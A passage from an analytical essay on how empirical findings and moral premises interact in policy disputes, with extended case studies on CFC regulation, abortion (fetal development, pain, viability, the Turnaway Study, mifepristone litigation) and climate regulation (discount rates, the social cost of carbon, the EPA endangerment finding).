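Legislators can also create a kind of agreement by writing a goal into law, so that a finding leads automatically to a rule. As Adler describes, this is how the US Clean Air Act came to require the Environmental Protection Agency to write rules in the 1970s for lead from smelters and factories, even though it was well known that most of the danger came from vehicles. Adler is too harsh about the results, because the agency also cut the lead in petrol under another part of the act, which probably did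 far more good. He is more convincing when he argues that an automatic trigger gives everyone who dislikes the rule a reason to attack the finding.

### A dispute that evidence only seemed to close

Researchers warned in 1974 that CFCs, chemicals once common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer. Others reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985, and governments agreed to restrict CFCs in the Montreal Protocol of 1987. In *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?* (2022), Taylor Dotson, a social scientist at New Mexico Tech, argues that substitutes, and not just the science, made the agreement possible. By his account, some firms had already begun to give up CFCs under public pressure, and the bans came largely after everyone had less to lose.

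Dotson's example of Greenpeace's CFC-free refrigerant is weak, because its engineers developed it in the early 1990s, too late to explain the original treaty, though it may have helped with the stricter limits that followed. His main point still seems right. Good substitutes made a ban cheap, so people who cared mostly about skin cancer and people who cared mostly about industry could both support it. Few people would have wanted a ban without the ozone findings, but the findings did not make anyone value the ozone layer more than their profits.

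Dotson also describes a case in which people made progress without sharing a goal. Massachusetts charges firms for using toxic chemicals, and its Toxics Use Reduction Institute helps them find safer alternatives they can afford. The firms did not have to care about detoxification for its own sake, because researchers had found them an option that suited both their values and the regulators'.

### Tornadoes with politics in them

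Pielke's two scenes are extremes, and most disputes contain some of each. Even the tornado raises questions of value if the basement holds only 30 of the 50 people. The group must then decide whether to put children first or those who couldn't reach another shelter, and whether to keep the door open for someone still crossing the car park. A forecaster can tell them how many minutes they have, but not how much risk the people inside should accept to help the person outside.

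Sheila Jasanoff of Harvard, who studies how science and politics interact, made a different objection in *Speaking Honestly to Power* (2008), a review of Pielke's book for American Scientist. She argued that the line between the two kinds of politics moves as knowledge grows. Scientific findings now constrain choices that people once treated as matters of lifestyle, such as burning a lot of carbon. She also noted that, given what biologists now know, no one can justify racial discrimination by claiming that skin colour goes with significant differences in ability.

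She is right that disputes can move from one type to the other, but the example of race shows the limits of this point. Biologists refuted an empirical premise that defenders of discrimination had relied on. Opponents of discrimination still needed the value premise that people deserve equal treatment, and most would say it holds whatever biologists find about group averages.

Jasanoff also thought that experts sometimes do more good by narrowing the options than by widening them, which Pielke usually prefers. Her example is the 1984 British report that proposed letting scientists experiment on human embryos only up to the fourteenth day. Politicians could accept this limit, and she thinks it served both science and the public. The example is a good argument for committees that negotiate but a weaker one for the authority of science, because the committee's chair was a philosopher, Mary Warnock,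 and its members had to decide how much protection an embryo is owed.

Her most far-reaching criticism is that values enter into the collection of facts, so even the tornado forecast is not purely factual. Pielke had already accepted much of this. In *Response to Lövbrand and Öberg*, Sarewitz and Pielke (2005) agreed that nobody can cleanly separate facts from values, but complained that saying so "does not get us very far toward practical alternatives".

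The philosopher Gregor Betz argues in *Is scientific climate policy advice paradoxical and undemocratic?* (2010) that shared values are more common than Pielke allows. He points out that learning a substance is highly toxic gives people a strong reason not to eat it, because they take for granted that dying is bad. He thinks climate scientists who call for action rely on a similar premise, that people should prevent famine and extreme weather if they can do so at reasonable cost.

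Almost everyone would accept that premise, but mainly because of the word "reasonable". Betz treats it as an empirical result that the cost of avoiding the damage is reasonable. Economists can estimate the cost, but calling it reasonable means weighing it against the harm it would prevent. The tornado group never had to do that because going down to the basement took almost no effort. Betz notes that people differ in how much they care about suffering far away or far in the future.

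## Abortion: what biology can and cannot establish

Pielke chose abortion as his example of a dispute that new knowledge would never end, yet people on both sides cite a great deal of biology and medicine. Some of that evidence is good, and some should affect the law. But people leave a value premise out of these arguments, and it is often the premise their opponents reject.

Ruth and Owen agreed that a road death is bad but differed over how bad. People who disagree about abortion often disagree about whether an embryo has any *moral status*, that is, whether its interests or life count in their own right. The main arguments about abortion combine views about moral status with claims about biology, medicine and women's lives.

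| Argument | Premise | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Against abortion, from the embryo's life | A living human organism exists from fertilisation | Empirical |
| | Every living human organism has the same moral status as an adult | Moral |
| | The state ought to forbid the killing of beings with that status | Moral |
| Against abortion, from pain | A fetus can feel pain from some stage of pregnancy | Mixed |
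| | Nobody should cause a fetus pain without a grave reason | Moral |
| For legal abortion, from the mind | An early fetus has never had an experience | Empirical |
| | A being that has never had an experience has no strong claim to life | Moral |
| For legal abortion, from the woman's body | Pregnancy takes over a woman's body for nine months and puts her health at risk | Empirical |
| | Nobody should have to lend their body to keep someone else alive | Moral |
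| For legal abortion, from consequences | Women who cannot get abortions end up worse off | Mixed |
| | The state should not impose those burdens to protect a fetus | Moral |
| For a limit at viability | A fetus can survive outside the womb from about 24 weeks | Mixed |
| | The state may protect a fetus once it could survive | Moral |

Mixed premises sound like findings but include a value judgement. Whether a fetus can feel pain depends partly on what counts as pain, and whether it can survive outside the womb depends partly on what chance of survival is high enough. The slogan "life begins at conception" is also mixed, because it can mean that a new organism exists or that someone exists whom the law should protect.

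The best case against abortion starts from human equality. Adults differ greatly in intelligence and self-awareness, yet most people think they matter equally. Opponents of abortion argue that adults matter equally because they are all human, and that a stricter test, such as the ability to reason, would exclude newborns as well as embryos.

Defenders of legal abortion can answer that people matter because they have minds, and that nothing can matter to an embryo, which has none. They can also argue that even if an embryo matters as much as a person, the law shouldn't force a woman to stay pregnant. The law doesn't generally make parents give blood or a kidney, even to save their own child, and pregnancy demands more of a woman's body than giving blood.

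### When a human organism begins

In *Biologists' Consensus on 'When Life Begins'* (2018), Steven Jacobs, then a graduate student at the University of Chicago, blamed much of the public argument on an ambiguity. People who ask when a human's life begins may be asking when biologists would classify something as a human, or when it deserves ethical and legal consideration. Jacobs asked 2,899 American adults who was best qualified to answer, and 81% chose biologists. He then asked biologists the biological question.

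Opponents of abortion now often cite Jacobs's finding that 95% of biologists say a human's life begins at fertilisation. Sahotra Sarkar, a philosopher and biologist at the University of Texas, reports in *When human life begins is a question of politics* (2021) that Jacobs invited 62,469 biologists and 5,502 replied, a response rate of about 9%. Sarkar also writes that the biologists chose between several options, but by Jacobs's own account they assessed three statements, all of which expressed the fertilisation view.

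Between 75% and 91% of the biologists accepted each statement, so the overall figure of 95% must include people who did not accept all three. The most popular statement was close to a textbook definition, that fertilisation in mammals produces a new organism at the first stage of its life cycle. The least popular was the explicit claim that fertilisation marks the beginning of a human's life. A later version, *The Scientific Consensus on When a Human's Life Begins* (2021), gives the overall figure as 5,337 of 5,577, or 96%.

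Sarkar compares the survey to asking 100 people about their favourite sport, hearing back only from the 37 football fans, and announcing that everyone loves football. The comparison is fair about the response rate, since nobody knows what the other 57,000 biologists think. But it also suggests that only people with a stake in the answer replied, which doesn't fit the results. Among respondents who called themselves very pro-choice, acceptance of the statements ranged from 69% to 90%. Sarkar also points out that only about 70 of the biologists signed the brief that Jacobs sent to the US Supreme Court, but a biologist could accept the statements and still refuse to sign a brief against abortion.

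Sarkar's more serious objection is that biology offers several plausible starting points. He cites the developmental biologist Scott Gilbert, who lists five: fertilisation, gastrulation (about two weeks later, when the embryo can no longer split into twins), the appearance of a characteristic brain-wave pattern at 24 to 27 weeks, viability and birth.

Gastrulation is a serious alternative to fertilisation as the point when a human organism begins, because it seems odd to say that one individual exists while the embryo could still become two. Defenders of fertilisation reply that a flatworm is one organism even though a biologist can cut it into two living worms. Viability and birth can't be when the organism begins, since something must already be alive to survive outside the womb. People who choose those stages are proposing a point at which the organism starts to matter morally. Sarkar's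 remark that skin cells also contain a full set of human DNA is a weaker objection to fertilisation than twinning, because a skin cell is part of an organism and an embryo is arguably a whole one.

A new human organism probably exists at fertilisation or within about two weeks of it. Justifying a law against abortion would still require the premise that every human organism has moral status. Jacobs agrees that the biological view "does not entail" that fetuses deserve legal consideration throughout pregnancy.

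### Futures and violinists

One way to supply the missing premise is to ask what makes killing wrong. The American philosopher Don Marquis did this in *Why Abortion Is Immoral* (1989), without deciding whether a fetus is a person. He argued that killing an adult is wrong because it takes away the victim's future experiences, projects and enjoyments. Since a typical fetus also has "a future like ours", he concluded that killing it is seriously wrong too.

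Marquis's theory explains why it is wrong to kill a baby who isn't yet self-aware, and it doesn't automatically make it wrong to end the life of a patient who faces nothing but pain. He also argued that the theory doesn't make contraception wrong, because before conception there is no particular being who loses a future.

Jeff McMahan gave an influential reply in *The Ethics of Killing* (2002), arguing that how bad a death is for the victim depends on both how good the lost future would have been and how closely the victim's mind connects them to it. A woman of 20 has plans and memories that link her to herself at 40, while an early fetus has none, so by this reasoning the fetus loses much less by dying. But a newborn has very few such links either, and most people think killing a newborn is about as wrong as killing can be. McMahan acknowledged this problem.

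Embryologists can't help here, because Marquis and McMahan could agree on every stage of fetal development.

In *A Defense of Abortion* (1971), Judith Jarvis Thomson assumed for the sake of argument that a fetus is a person from conception. She asked readers to imagine waking up in bed attached to a famous violinist. He has a fatal kidney disease, only your blood can save him, and his admirers have kidnapped you and connected his circulation to yours. If you stay for nine months he will recover, and if you unplug yourself he will die. Thomson thought that staying would be very kind but that you don't have to do it, because the violinist's right to life doesn't include the use of your body.

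Critics object that the story fits pregnancy from rape much better than pregnancy from consensual sex, since a woman who chose to have sex bears some responsibility for the fetus's need. Thomson anticipated this objection and imagined seeds that drift through the air and grow into people if they settle in a carpet. She argued that someone who fits good window screens but gets a seed anyway because one is faulty doesn't owe it the use of the house. People who think pregnancy is a foreseeable result of sex probably won't be persuaded, and they can add that parents owe more to their children than to strangers.

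Another common reply is that unplugging the violinist lets his disease kill him, whereas an abortion kills the fetus. The strength of this reply depends on the abortion method. Abortion pills make the womb shed the embryo, which is quite like unplugging, but the usual surgical method in the second trimester is not.

Thomson did not defend every abortion. She thought it would be indecent for a woman to have one in the seventh month just to avoid postponing a trip abroad. If staying connected to the violinist took only an hour, she thought you ought to do it. Facts about what pregnancy involves matter to her argument, but only after someone has decided how much one person must sacrifice for another.

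### When a fetus could feel pain

Doctors count the weeks of pregnancy from the woman's last period, about two weeks before fertilisation. On that count, the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists (RCOG), the British professional body, concluded in 2022 that a fetus is unlikely to feel pain before 28 weeks. The RCOG also concluded that there is "no basis" for giving a fetus pain relief before an abortion in the first or second trimester, as quoted by Mohamed, Reissland and Anand in *An evidence-based discussion of fetal pain and stress*.

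The neuroscientist Maria Fitzgerald set out the reasoning behind the review in a conference talk, *RCOG update on fetal awareness* (2024). A fetus in the second trimester pulls away from a needle, but this may be only a reflex. Researchers can't ask a fetus what it feels, so they study babies born early. Before about 33 weeks, these babies move and grimace the same way whether a nurse pricks their heel for a blood sample or someone lightly touches it. The nerve fibres that carry sensation into the cortex, the brain's outer layer, don't grow in until 23 to 24 weeks.

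Stuart Derbyshire, a psychologist, once went much further than the RCOG, suggesting that anything properly called pain needs about a year of brain development after birth (Dominsky and Solt 2026, *Fetal Pain*). In 2020 he changed his mind. He and John Bockmann argued that an immediate, unreflective kind of pain may be possible from as early as 12 weeks. They cited a patient who still felt pain after extensive damage to the parts of the cortex that most scientists thought necessary for it. They also pointed to the subplate, a temporary layer beneath the developing cortex that receives its first connections at around 12 weeks. In ferrets, sounds produce organised activity in this layer.

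Derbyshire and Bockmann said the evidence no longer rules out early fetal pain, and the RCOG said early pain is unlikely, so both could be right. But they disagree about the view that pain needs a working cortex, which *The fetal pain paradox* calls "cortical necessity". They may also differ over what counts as pain, though both say they were looking for the most basic kind.

Experiments have established that the fetus has a stress response. In the 1990s, researchers in London took blood or gave transfusions through a needle in one of two places. When the needle went through the fetus's abdomen, its stress hormones rose within minutes. They did not rise when the needle went into the umbilical cord where it joins the placenta, which has no nerves. Giving the fetus a strong painkiller first reduced the response. Dominsky and Solt conclude that this response exists from 18 to 20 weeks, but that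 no one has shown whether it involves conscious pain. The same caution applies to the heel-prick studies, because a baby might feel a difference that its face doesn't show.

Bockmann and Derbyshire hold opposite views on abortion. One thinks it is necessary for women's health and autonomy, and the other thinks it violates the duty to do no harm. They agree about the evidence, and that doctors should consider pain relief for the fetus in later abortions. But one would leave the decision to the clinical team and the woman, and the other would make pain relief standard in the second trimester.

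American legislators have used the possibility of fetal pain to justify different laws. Nebraska banned most abortions from 20 weeks after fertilisation in 2010, citing evidence that a fetus can feel pain by then. In 2016 Utah required doctors to give an anaesthetic at about the same stage. Utah's law assumes only that doctors should spare a fetus pain that it might feel. That assumption isn't enough to justify Nebraska's ban, because an anaesthetic would deal with the pain. Supporters of the ban must also think that the fetus's life is worth protecting, and in that case it isn't clear why pain should determine the cutoff. Pain also has no bearing on most abortions, since over 90% of those in rich countries with fairly liberal laws take place before 13 weeks.

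### Why viability moves

Viability is the stage at which a fetus could survive outside the womb with medical help. In *Roe v. Wade* (1973), the US Supreme Court allowed states to ban abortion from viability, which it put at about 28 weeks and perhaps as early as 24. Doctors now usually put it at about 24 weeks or slightly earlier, because of ventilators, steroids that help the lungs mature and better intensive care. A boy born in Iowa in 2024 at exactly 21 weeks survived.

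Survival also depends on whether doctors treat the baby. Edward Bell and colleagues (2022) followed very premature babies at American research hospitals and found that 11% of those born at 22 weeks lived to go home, compared with 30% of those born at 22 weeks whom doctors actively treated. Researchers can measure these rates, but they can't measure whether a 30% chance of survival is enough to call a fetus viable.

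It is harder to explain why viability should matter. In *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022), the decision that overturned *Roe*, Justice Samuel Alito asked whether a fetus in an American city could have a moral status that an identical fetus in a remote part of a poor country lacks. His objection is very strong if viability is supposed to mark moral status, because a new incubator can make a fetus viable without changing the fetus itself.

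Viability makes more sense as a dividing line with a premise like Thomson's. Before viability, only the pregnant woman can keep the fetus alive, so the state can't protect it without requiring the use of her body. Afterwards, other people can in principle take over. A line drawn for this reason should move with technology and even with the distance to a good hospital. But the same reason seems to give a woman the right to end the pregnancy after viability by early delivery, with the baby kept alive if possible, even though early delivery can badly harm the baby. If engineers ever build an artificial womb that works from the first weeks, people who defend abortion because of the burden on women's bodies will no longer agree with people who defend it because women shouldn't have to become mothers.

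### What happens to women whom clinics turn away

Comparing women who have abortions with women who choose to give birth reveals little about the effects of refusing an abortion, because the two groups wanted different things. Diana Greene Foster and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco, made a better comparison in the Turnaway Study. Between 2008 and 2010 they recruited women at 30 American clinics that refused abortions beyond a certain stage of pregnancy. They compared 231 women who were refused because they arrived up to three weeks past the limit with 452 who had abortions after arriving up to two weeks before it. They also followed 273 women who had abortions in the first trimester, and interviewed everyone they could every six months for five years.

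Six months later, the women who had been refused an abortion and given birth had nearly four times the odds of living below the federal poverty line than women who had got abortions just in time. (This doesn't mean that four times as many of them were poor.) The gap shrank but lasted for about four years. The women who were turned away were more anxious at first, but the two groups' mental health soon became similar, and the researchers found no sign that abortion had caused lasting psychological harm.

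Critics such as David Reardon, a researcher who opposes abortion, have stressed that many women are missing from the study. Fewer than four in ten of the women recruiters approached agreed to take part, and roughly four in ten participants had dropped out by the end. If the women most distressed by their abortions tended to refuse or leave, the study would make abortion look better than it is. Critics also note that women close to a clinic's gestational limit are not typical, since most abortions happen much earlier.

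The critics have a good point about emotions, which only the women can report. The financial results are harder to dismiss, because Sarah Miller, Laura Wherry and Foster later checked them against credit records. The two groups had similar finances in the years before the pregnancy. Afterwards, overdue debt among the women turned away rose by 78% from its earlier level, and records of events such as bankruptcies and evictions rose by 81%.

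Opponents of abortion can point to another finding from the study. A week after clinics refused them, 65% of the women still wished they could have had the abortion, and five years later only 4% did. People can reasonably take this to mean that the refusals did less harm than the financial results suggest. But a mother may be glad that her child exists and still be worse off because she had no choice, so her answer doesn't show that the clinic was right to refuse her.

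Even a perfect Turnaway Study would support legal abortion only with the further premise that the state should not impose these burdens for the sake of a fetus. Someone who thinks a fetus matters as much as a child will reject that premise, because nobody may kill a child to escape debt, and will probably say that the state should give these mothers money. Someone who accepts Thomson's argument hardly needs the study. The study should matter most to people who give the fetus some moral status but less than a child's, and there may be many of them.

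### How findings entered the law

The Mississippi law in *Dobbs* banned most abortions after 15 weeks, and the legislators prefaced it with a list of developmental facts, such as when the heart starts beating. They also wrote that by 12 weeks a fetus has taken on the human form "in all relevant respects". An embryologist can check when the heart starts beating, but deciding which respects are relevant is a moral judgement.

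The majority held that the Constitution does not protect a right to abortion, and it did not rest that decision on these facts. It said states may restrict abortion for any legitimate reason, including respect for life before birth and the reduction of fetal pain. It declined to say when a fetus acquires rights, and it called the effect of abortion rights on women's lives an empirical question that is hard for a court to assess. The ruling left abortion policy to voters and legislators, as Ireland had done in 2018 with a referendum that followed a citizens' assembly. It also allowed states to act on disputed findings, because courts no longer had to weigh the evidence closely.

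"Heartbeat" laws rely on a finding more directly. The Texas Heartbeat Act of 2021 bans abortion once a doctor can detect cardiac activity, usually at about six weeks. Many doctors object to the word "heartbeat" because at that stage an ultrasound picks up the pulsing of a heart that hasn't finished forming. The Texas legislators wrote that the heartbeat is a key predictor that a pregnancy will end in a live birth, and miscarriage does become less likely after doctors detect it. But if the law protects embryos because they have a good chance of being born, it still needs a reason to treat that chance as decisive, and the dispute over the word "heartbeat" doesn't provide one.

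By September 2026, 13 states had banned abortion at all stages of pregnancy and another four from about six weeks, according to the Associated Press article *Pills are keeping abortion accessible even where it's banned* (2026).

### The dispute over mifepristone

Since *Dobbs*, much of the fight has moved to mifepristone, one of the two drugs in the most common method of abortion in the United States. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it in 2000 and in 2023 formally dropped the rule that patients had to collect it in person. Doctors in states where abortion is legal can now prescribe it online and post it to women in states with bans. According to one survey, 770 to 900 women in Louisiana got abortions this way, or from prescribers in other states, each month in 2025.

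The legal argument is largely about safety. In 2025 Jamie Bryan Hall and Ryan Anderson of the Ethics and Public Policy Center, a conservative think tank, analysed insurance claims and reported that about 11% of women had a serious adverse event within 45 days of taking mifepristone. The FDA's label, which relies on clinical trials, puts the figure below 0.5%. The gap comes partly from what Hall and Anderson counted. Critics objected that the total included ectopic pregnancies, which the drug doesn't cause, and follow-up treatment to complete an abortion, which doctors don't normally class as a serious complication. These objections are strong. A 2024 study of about 6,000 online prescriptions found that more than 99% of patients had no serious adverse event.

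The Trump administration's FDA began a new safety review in September 2025. On 1 May 2026 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, sided with Louisiana and suspended the 2023 rule nationwide. WBRZ's *U.S. Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals issues stay against mail-order access* (2026) reports that the judges relied on the FDA's admission that it had not adequately studied whether remote prescribing is safe. The Supreme Court then blocked that order without giving reasons. According to JURIST's *Supreme Court preserves telehealth access to abortion pill mifepristone pending appeal* (2026), the block lasts until the Fifth Circuit decides the appeal and the Supreme Court deals with any further request to hear the case. Justices Thomas and Alito dissented.

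For now, women can still get the pills by post. When the Fifth Circuit heard the appeal in September, its judges questioned whether Louisiana had the right to sue (Law360, *5th Circ. Appears Skeptical Of La. Abortion Pill Suit*). The FDA has told a court that it expects to finish its review by March 2027. Heidi Overton, the nominee to lead the agency, had criticised the looser rules but called the drug safe and effective at a Senate hearing (Russo, 2026, *Trump's FDA pick Heidi Overton calls vaccines, mifepristone safe and effective*). She was later short of Republican votes (CBS News, *Trump FDA nominee Heidi Overton struggling to win enough GOP support*).

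The lack of an adequate study supports a return to the old rule only if a drug should stay under tight control until someone proves that looser control is safe. Other judges seem to have weighed the matter differently, since federal courts in Hawaii and Virginia found the present rules too restrictive. Some of the safety argument deserves attention regardless of one's views on abortion. Rosalie Markezich, who is suing alongside Louisiana, says she was coerced into taking the pills, and a doctor who sees a patient in person may be more likely to notice coercion.

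Safety is probably not what divides the two sides. If the FDA found that abortion pills sent by mail were perfectly safe, Louisiana would still want to stop them, because it bans abortion by any method. If the agency found a serious danger, supporters of legal abortion might accept a compulsory clinic visit but would not accept a ban.

### What a ban achieves

Evidence is more useful for judging whether a law does what its supporters want. Opponents of abortion want fewer abortions, and the American bans have achieved this only in part. The Guttmacher Institute, a research group that supports abortion rights, estimates that the country had just over a million abortions in both 2023 and 2024, up from 930,000 in 2020. The bans fell short in large part because women travelled to other states or received pills by post. Still, Suzanne Bell and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University (2025) estimated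 that 14 states with bans had about 22,000 more births than expected, an increase of 1.7%.

The same group, in a study led by Alison Gemmill, estimated that about 480 more infants than expected died in those states. Many of them had severe abnormalities, and their mothers might otherwise have ended the pregnancy. Supporters and opponents of the bans can accept this estimate and still disagree about whether to count these deaths against the bans. People who give a fetus the same moral status as a baby can argue that most of these infants would have died anyway, before birth, while people who don't can argue that the bans made parents go through a birth and a death they could have avoided.

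Policies other than a ban could reduce abortions. From 2009 Colorado offered free long-acting contraceptives, such as implants, at family planning clinics, and within several years births and abortions among teenagers had both fallen by about half. State officials gave the programme much of the credit. But teenage births were falling across the country, and the economists Jason Lindo and Analisa Packham estimated that the programme itself cut them by about 6% over five years in the counties with clinics. Someone who wants fewer abortions and doesn't object to contraception has good reason to support a programme like this, and better reason if that estimate is too low.

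## Climate regulation: from warming to a rule

Hardly anyone in the dispute over greenhouse gases denies that the victims of floods and heatwaves matter morally, whereas many people deny that an embryo does. The argument is mostly about how much harm emissions do and how much people should give up to prevent it. Scientists and economists can answer much of that. The usual case for regulation has four steps: emissions warm the planet, the warming does damage, the damage has a price, and the price justifies a rule. The evidence is strongest for the first step, and value choices matter more in the later ones.

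### Emissions, warming and damage

The air contained about 280 parts per million of carbon dioxide before industrialisation and 423 in 2024. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that summarises climate research for governments, concluded in 2021 that people had caused practically all the warming since the late nineteenth century. Both findings are about as secure as scientific findings get.

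How much more warming to expect is less certain. The IPCC thought that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would probably warm the planet by 2.5 to 4°C in the long run. A forecast for a given year also depends on how much people emit before then, so it is conditional, like the forecast of 10 fewer road deaths. Even the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used a fairly ordinary forecast when it abolished its limits on greenhouse gases from vehicles in February 2026. Its staff assumed a middling path for world emissions, and the EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026) gives the resulting warming as 2.66°C above pre-industrial temperatures by 2100, with a range of 1.86 to 3.87°C. The agency said it accepted the model only for the sake of argument.

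Economists know much less about what such warming would cost. William Nordhaus of Yale University, in the 2016 version of his model, put the damage from 3°C at about 2% of world output. Peter Howard and Thomas Sterner pooled earlier estimates in 2017 and got 7% to 10%. Adrien Bilal and Diego Känzig estimated in 2024 that 1°C of warming lowers output by 12%. In December 2025 Nature retracted a paper that had forecast a 19% loss of world income by mid-century, after other researchers found that faulty data from Uzbekistan had distorted the result. These disagreements are about facts, and better data could in principle narrow them, though Daniel Sarewitz has argued that climate research often gives each side more to cite.

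Adding up the damage requires value choices. In a widely used estimate that Kevin Rennert and colleagues published in Nature in 2022, about half the total came from deaths in extreme temperatures. They valued each death according to the income of the country where it happens, so a death in a country with a tenth of American income counted for roughly a tenth as much as an American one. Defenders of this method say that poorer people spend less to avoid risks and that the figure reflects what they would pay. But a Bangladeshi farmer who faces worse floods, like the child crossing the road, hasn't agreed to the risk. When economists used values of this kind for the IPCC's 1995 report, governments of poorer countries objected strongly.

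### A dollar a century from now

A tonne of carbon dioxide emitted today will do much of its damage after the people who emitted it have died. To compare that damage with the cost of preventing it now, economists use a *discount rate*, the yearly percentage by which they mark down future costs and benefits against present ones. Most of them think about the rate with a formula named after Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher who worked out the theory behind it in 1928:

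r = δ + ηg

Here r is the discount rate, and g is the yearly growth in what the average person consumes. Pure time preference, δ (delta), is the yearly percentage by which a person's well-being counts for less merely because it comes later. The last symbol, η (eta), measures how quickly an extra dollar loses importance as people get richer. If η is 1, a dollar matters half as much to someone who consumes twice as much, and if η is 2, it matters a quarter as much. So the formula can discount a loss in 2126 both because it is far off and because the people who suffer it will probably be richer than people are now.

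In a 2006 review for the British government, the economist Nicholas Stern used figures that give a discount rate of 0.1 + 1 × 1.3 = 1.4%. Nordhaus's model at the time gave 1.5 + 2 × 2 = 5.5%. Suppose that today's emissions will cause $1 trillion of damage in 100 years. At Stern's rate, that damage is worth $1 trillion ÷ 1.014¹⁰⁰ today, or about $249 billion. At Nordhaus's rate, it is worth $1 trillion ÷ 1.055¹⁰⁰, or about $4.7 billion. Stern's rate would therefore justify spending up to about fifty times as much as Nordhaus's to prevent the same harm.

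| | δ | η | g | r | Value today of $1 trillion in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | $249 billion |
| Stern, with Nordhaus's δ | 1.5% | 1 | 1.3% | 2.8% | $63 billion |
| Nordhaus, with Stern's g | 1.5% | 2 | 1.3% | 4.1% | $18 billion |
| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 2 | 2% | 5.5% | $4.7 billion |

Only g is purely a forecast. If Nordhaus had accepted Stern's growth forecast, his figure would have risen to $18 billion, but Stern's would still have been almost fourteen times as large.

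Stern defended his low rate on ethical grounds. A child born in 2126 will feel heat or hunger as much as a child born today, and he saw no reason to count her suffering for less because of her date of birth. Ramsey had taken the same view and called the practice "ethically indefensible". Stern kept δ slightly above zero only to allow for the chance that humanity won't survive. (Even 0.1% a year adds up to a chance of almost 10% over a century.)

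Nordhaus thought that economists should not choose the discount rate from first principles. He picked δ and η so that his model matched the returns that investors earn. The best argument for doing this is that investing money can leave future generations richer than spending it on preventing climate damage. If a country spends $100 billion now to prevent $1 trillion of damage in 2126, its descendants are $1 trillion better off. If it invests the $100 billion at 5.5% and leaves them the proceeds, they get about $21 trillion. Nordhaus also argued that Stern's method has absurd results. He imagined a flaw in the climate system that would cost the world 0.1% of its consumption every year from 2200 onwards, and calculated that, on Stern's assumptions, people today should give up 56% of a year's consumption to remove it.

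The investment argument holds only if somebody invests the money and the proceeds reach the people harmed by climate change. Nobody has set up such a fund, so Brennan's objection to cost-benefit analysis applies here too. Market returns also reflect how people trade their own present against their future, and those who will be alive in 2126 have no say in today's markets. Markets don't give a single rate either. From 2003, American officials used both 7%, based on the return on business investment, and 3%, based on government bonds. The $1 trillion is worth about $1.2 billion today at 7% and about $52 billion at 3%.

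Partha Dasgupta, an economist at Cambridge, pointed out that Stern cared a great deal about equality between generations but, with η at only 1, not very much about equality between rich and poor. Raising η would give more weight to the poor, but it would also raise the discount rate, because people in 2126 will probably be richer than people today. With η at 1, a dollar lost by a farmer who lives on $1,000 a year counts fifty times as much as a dollar lost by an American who lives on $50,000. American agencies have been inconsistent in using this reasoning to give less weight to the losses of richer descendants while leaving it out of their main estimates when the losers are poor foreigners.

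Experts disagree less about the discount rate than Stern and Nordhaus did. Moritz Drupp and colleagues surveyed about 200 specialists in discounting and reported in 2018 that more than three-quarters would accept a rate of 2%, at which the $1 trillion is worth $138 billion. The survey is useful to a government that needs a number, but like the survey of biologists on when life begins, it records what experts think about a question that is only partly in their field.

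### The price of a tonne

The *social cost of carbon* is the money value of all the future damage from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide, discounted to the present. Officials use it as a threshold. A rule that avoids emissions at a cost of $100 a tonne is worth having if the damage is $190 a tonne but not if it is $51. American officials have used both figures, and some much lower ones, for a tonne emitted in 2020.

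| Administration | Whose damage counts | Discount rate | Dollars per tonne |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obama, 2016 (Biden restored the figure in 2021) | The world's | 3% | 51 |
| Trump, first term | Americans' only | 3% | about 7 |
| Trump, first term | Americans' only | 7% | about 1 |
| Biden, 2023 | The world's | 2% | 190 |
| Trump, since 2025 | – | – | no figure |

The fall from $51 to $7 came almost entirely from a decision about standing, meaning whose harms count. Defenders of the lower figure say that American agencies answer to Americans. Their opponents say that if every country reasoned this way, none would do much about a problem they all share. The further fall to $1 came from a higher discount rate.

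The rise to $190 had more mixed causes. Rennert and colleagues, whose model resembles the one the EPA used, got $80 at a 3% discount rate and $185 at 2%. Newer climate and damage research probably added about $30 to the old $51, and the lower rate more than $100. The EPA based its 2% on the returns on government bonds, which had fallen for decades, rather than on Stern's ethics.

On the day he returned to office in January 2025, President Trump disbanded the group of officials who had calculated these figures. In May his budget office told agencies to stop pricing greenhouse gas emissions unless a law plainly requires it. Some states, such as New York, still use their own figures. Critics of the social cost of carbon are right that it is very uncertain, and Rennert and colleagues gave a range from $44 to $413. But that range doesn't include zero, and leaving the damage out of the calculation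 has the same effect as pricing it at zero.

The most detailed recent estimates come from *Losing the Endangerment Finding*, a series by the Washington research institute Resources for the Future. In November 2026 the series estimated that the repeal of greenhouse gas limits on cars and power plants, together with a further rollback the EPA has announced, would cause 95,000 early deaths from ordinary air pollution between 2032 and 2050. For power plants, it valued the health losses alone at more than double the savings the EPA expects. Someone who puts the social cost of carbon at zero could therefore still conclude that the power plant repeal costs more than it saves. That conclusion depends on giving the deaths a monetary value, however, and in January 2026 the EPA stopped calculating the monetary value of health benefits from air pollution rules, according to *The Legal Case Against the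 EPA’s Rescission of the Endangerment Finding*.

Agreeing on a price for carbon dioxide wouldn't determine which rule to adopt. A carbon tax, a limit on car exhausts and a subsidy for heat pumps might each avoid a tonne for less than $190, but they would divide the cost very differently among drivers, taxpayers and coal miners.

### When a law supplies the value premise

Legislators can settle some of this in advance. The British Parliament has committed the country to net zero emissions by 2050, so officials price a tonne of emissions by what it costs to meet that target and don't need to estimate the damage it does. Their central figure for 2020 was £241 a tonne. Parliament decides how strict the target should be.

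The US Congress did something similar in the Clean Air Act, long before most politicians had heard of global warming. Section 202(a) requires the EPA Administrator to set standards for any pollutant from new vehicles that in his judgement contributes to air pollution that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare". The argument for a rule then has a simple form.

1. If vehicle emissions contribute to air pollution that may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare, the EPA must limit them.
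2. Vehicle emissions of greenhouse gases do contribute to such pollution.
3. So the EPA must limit them.

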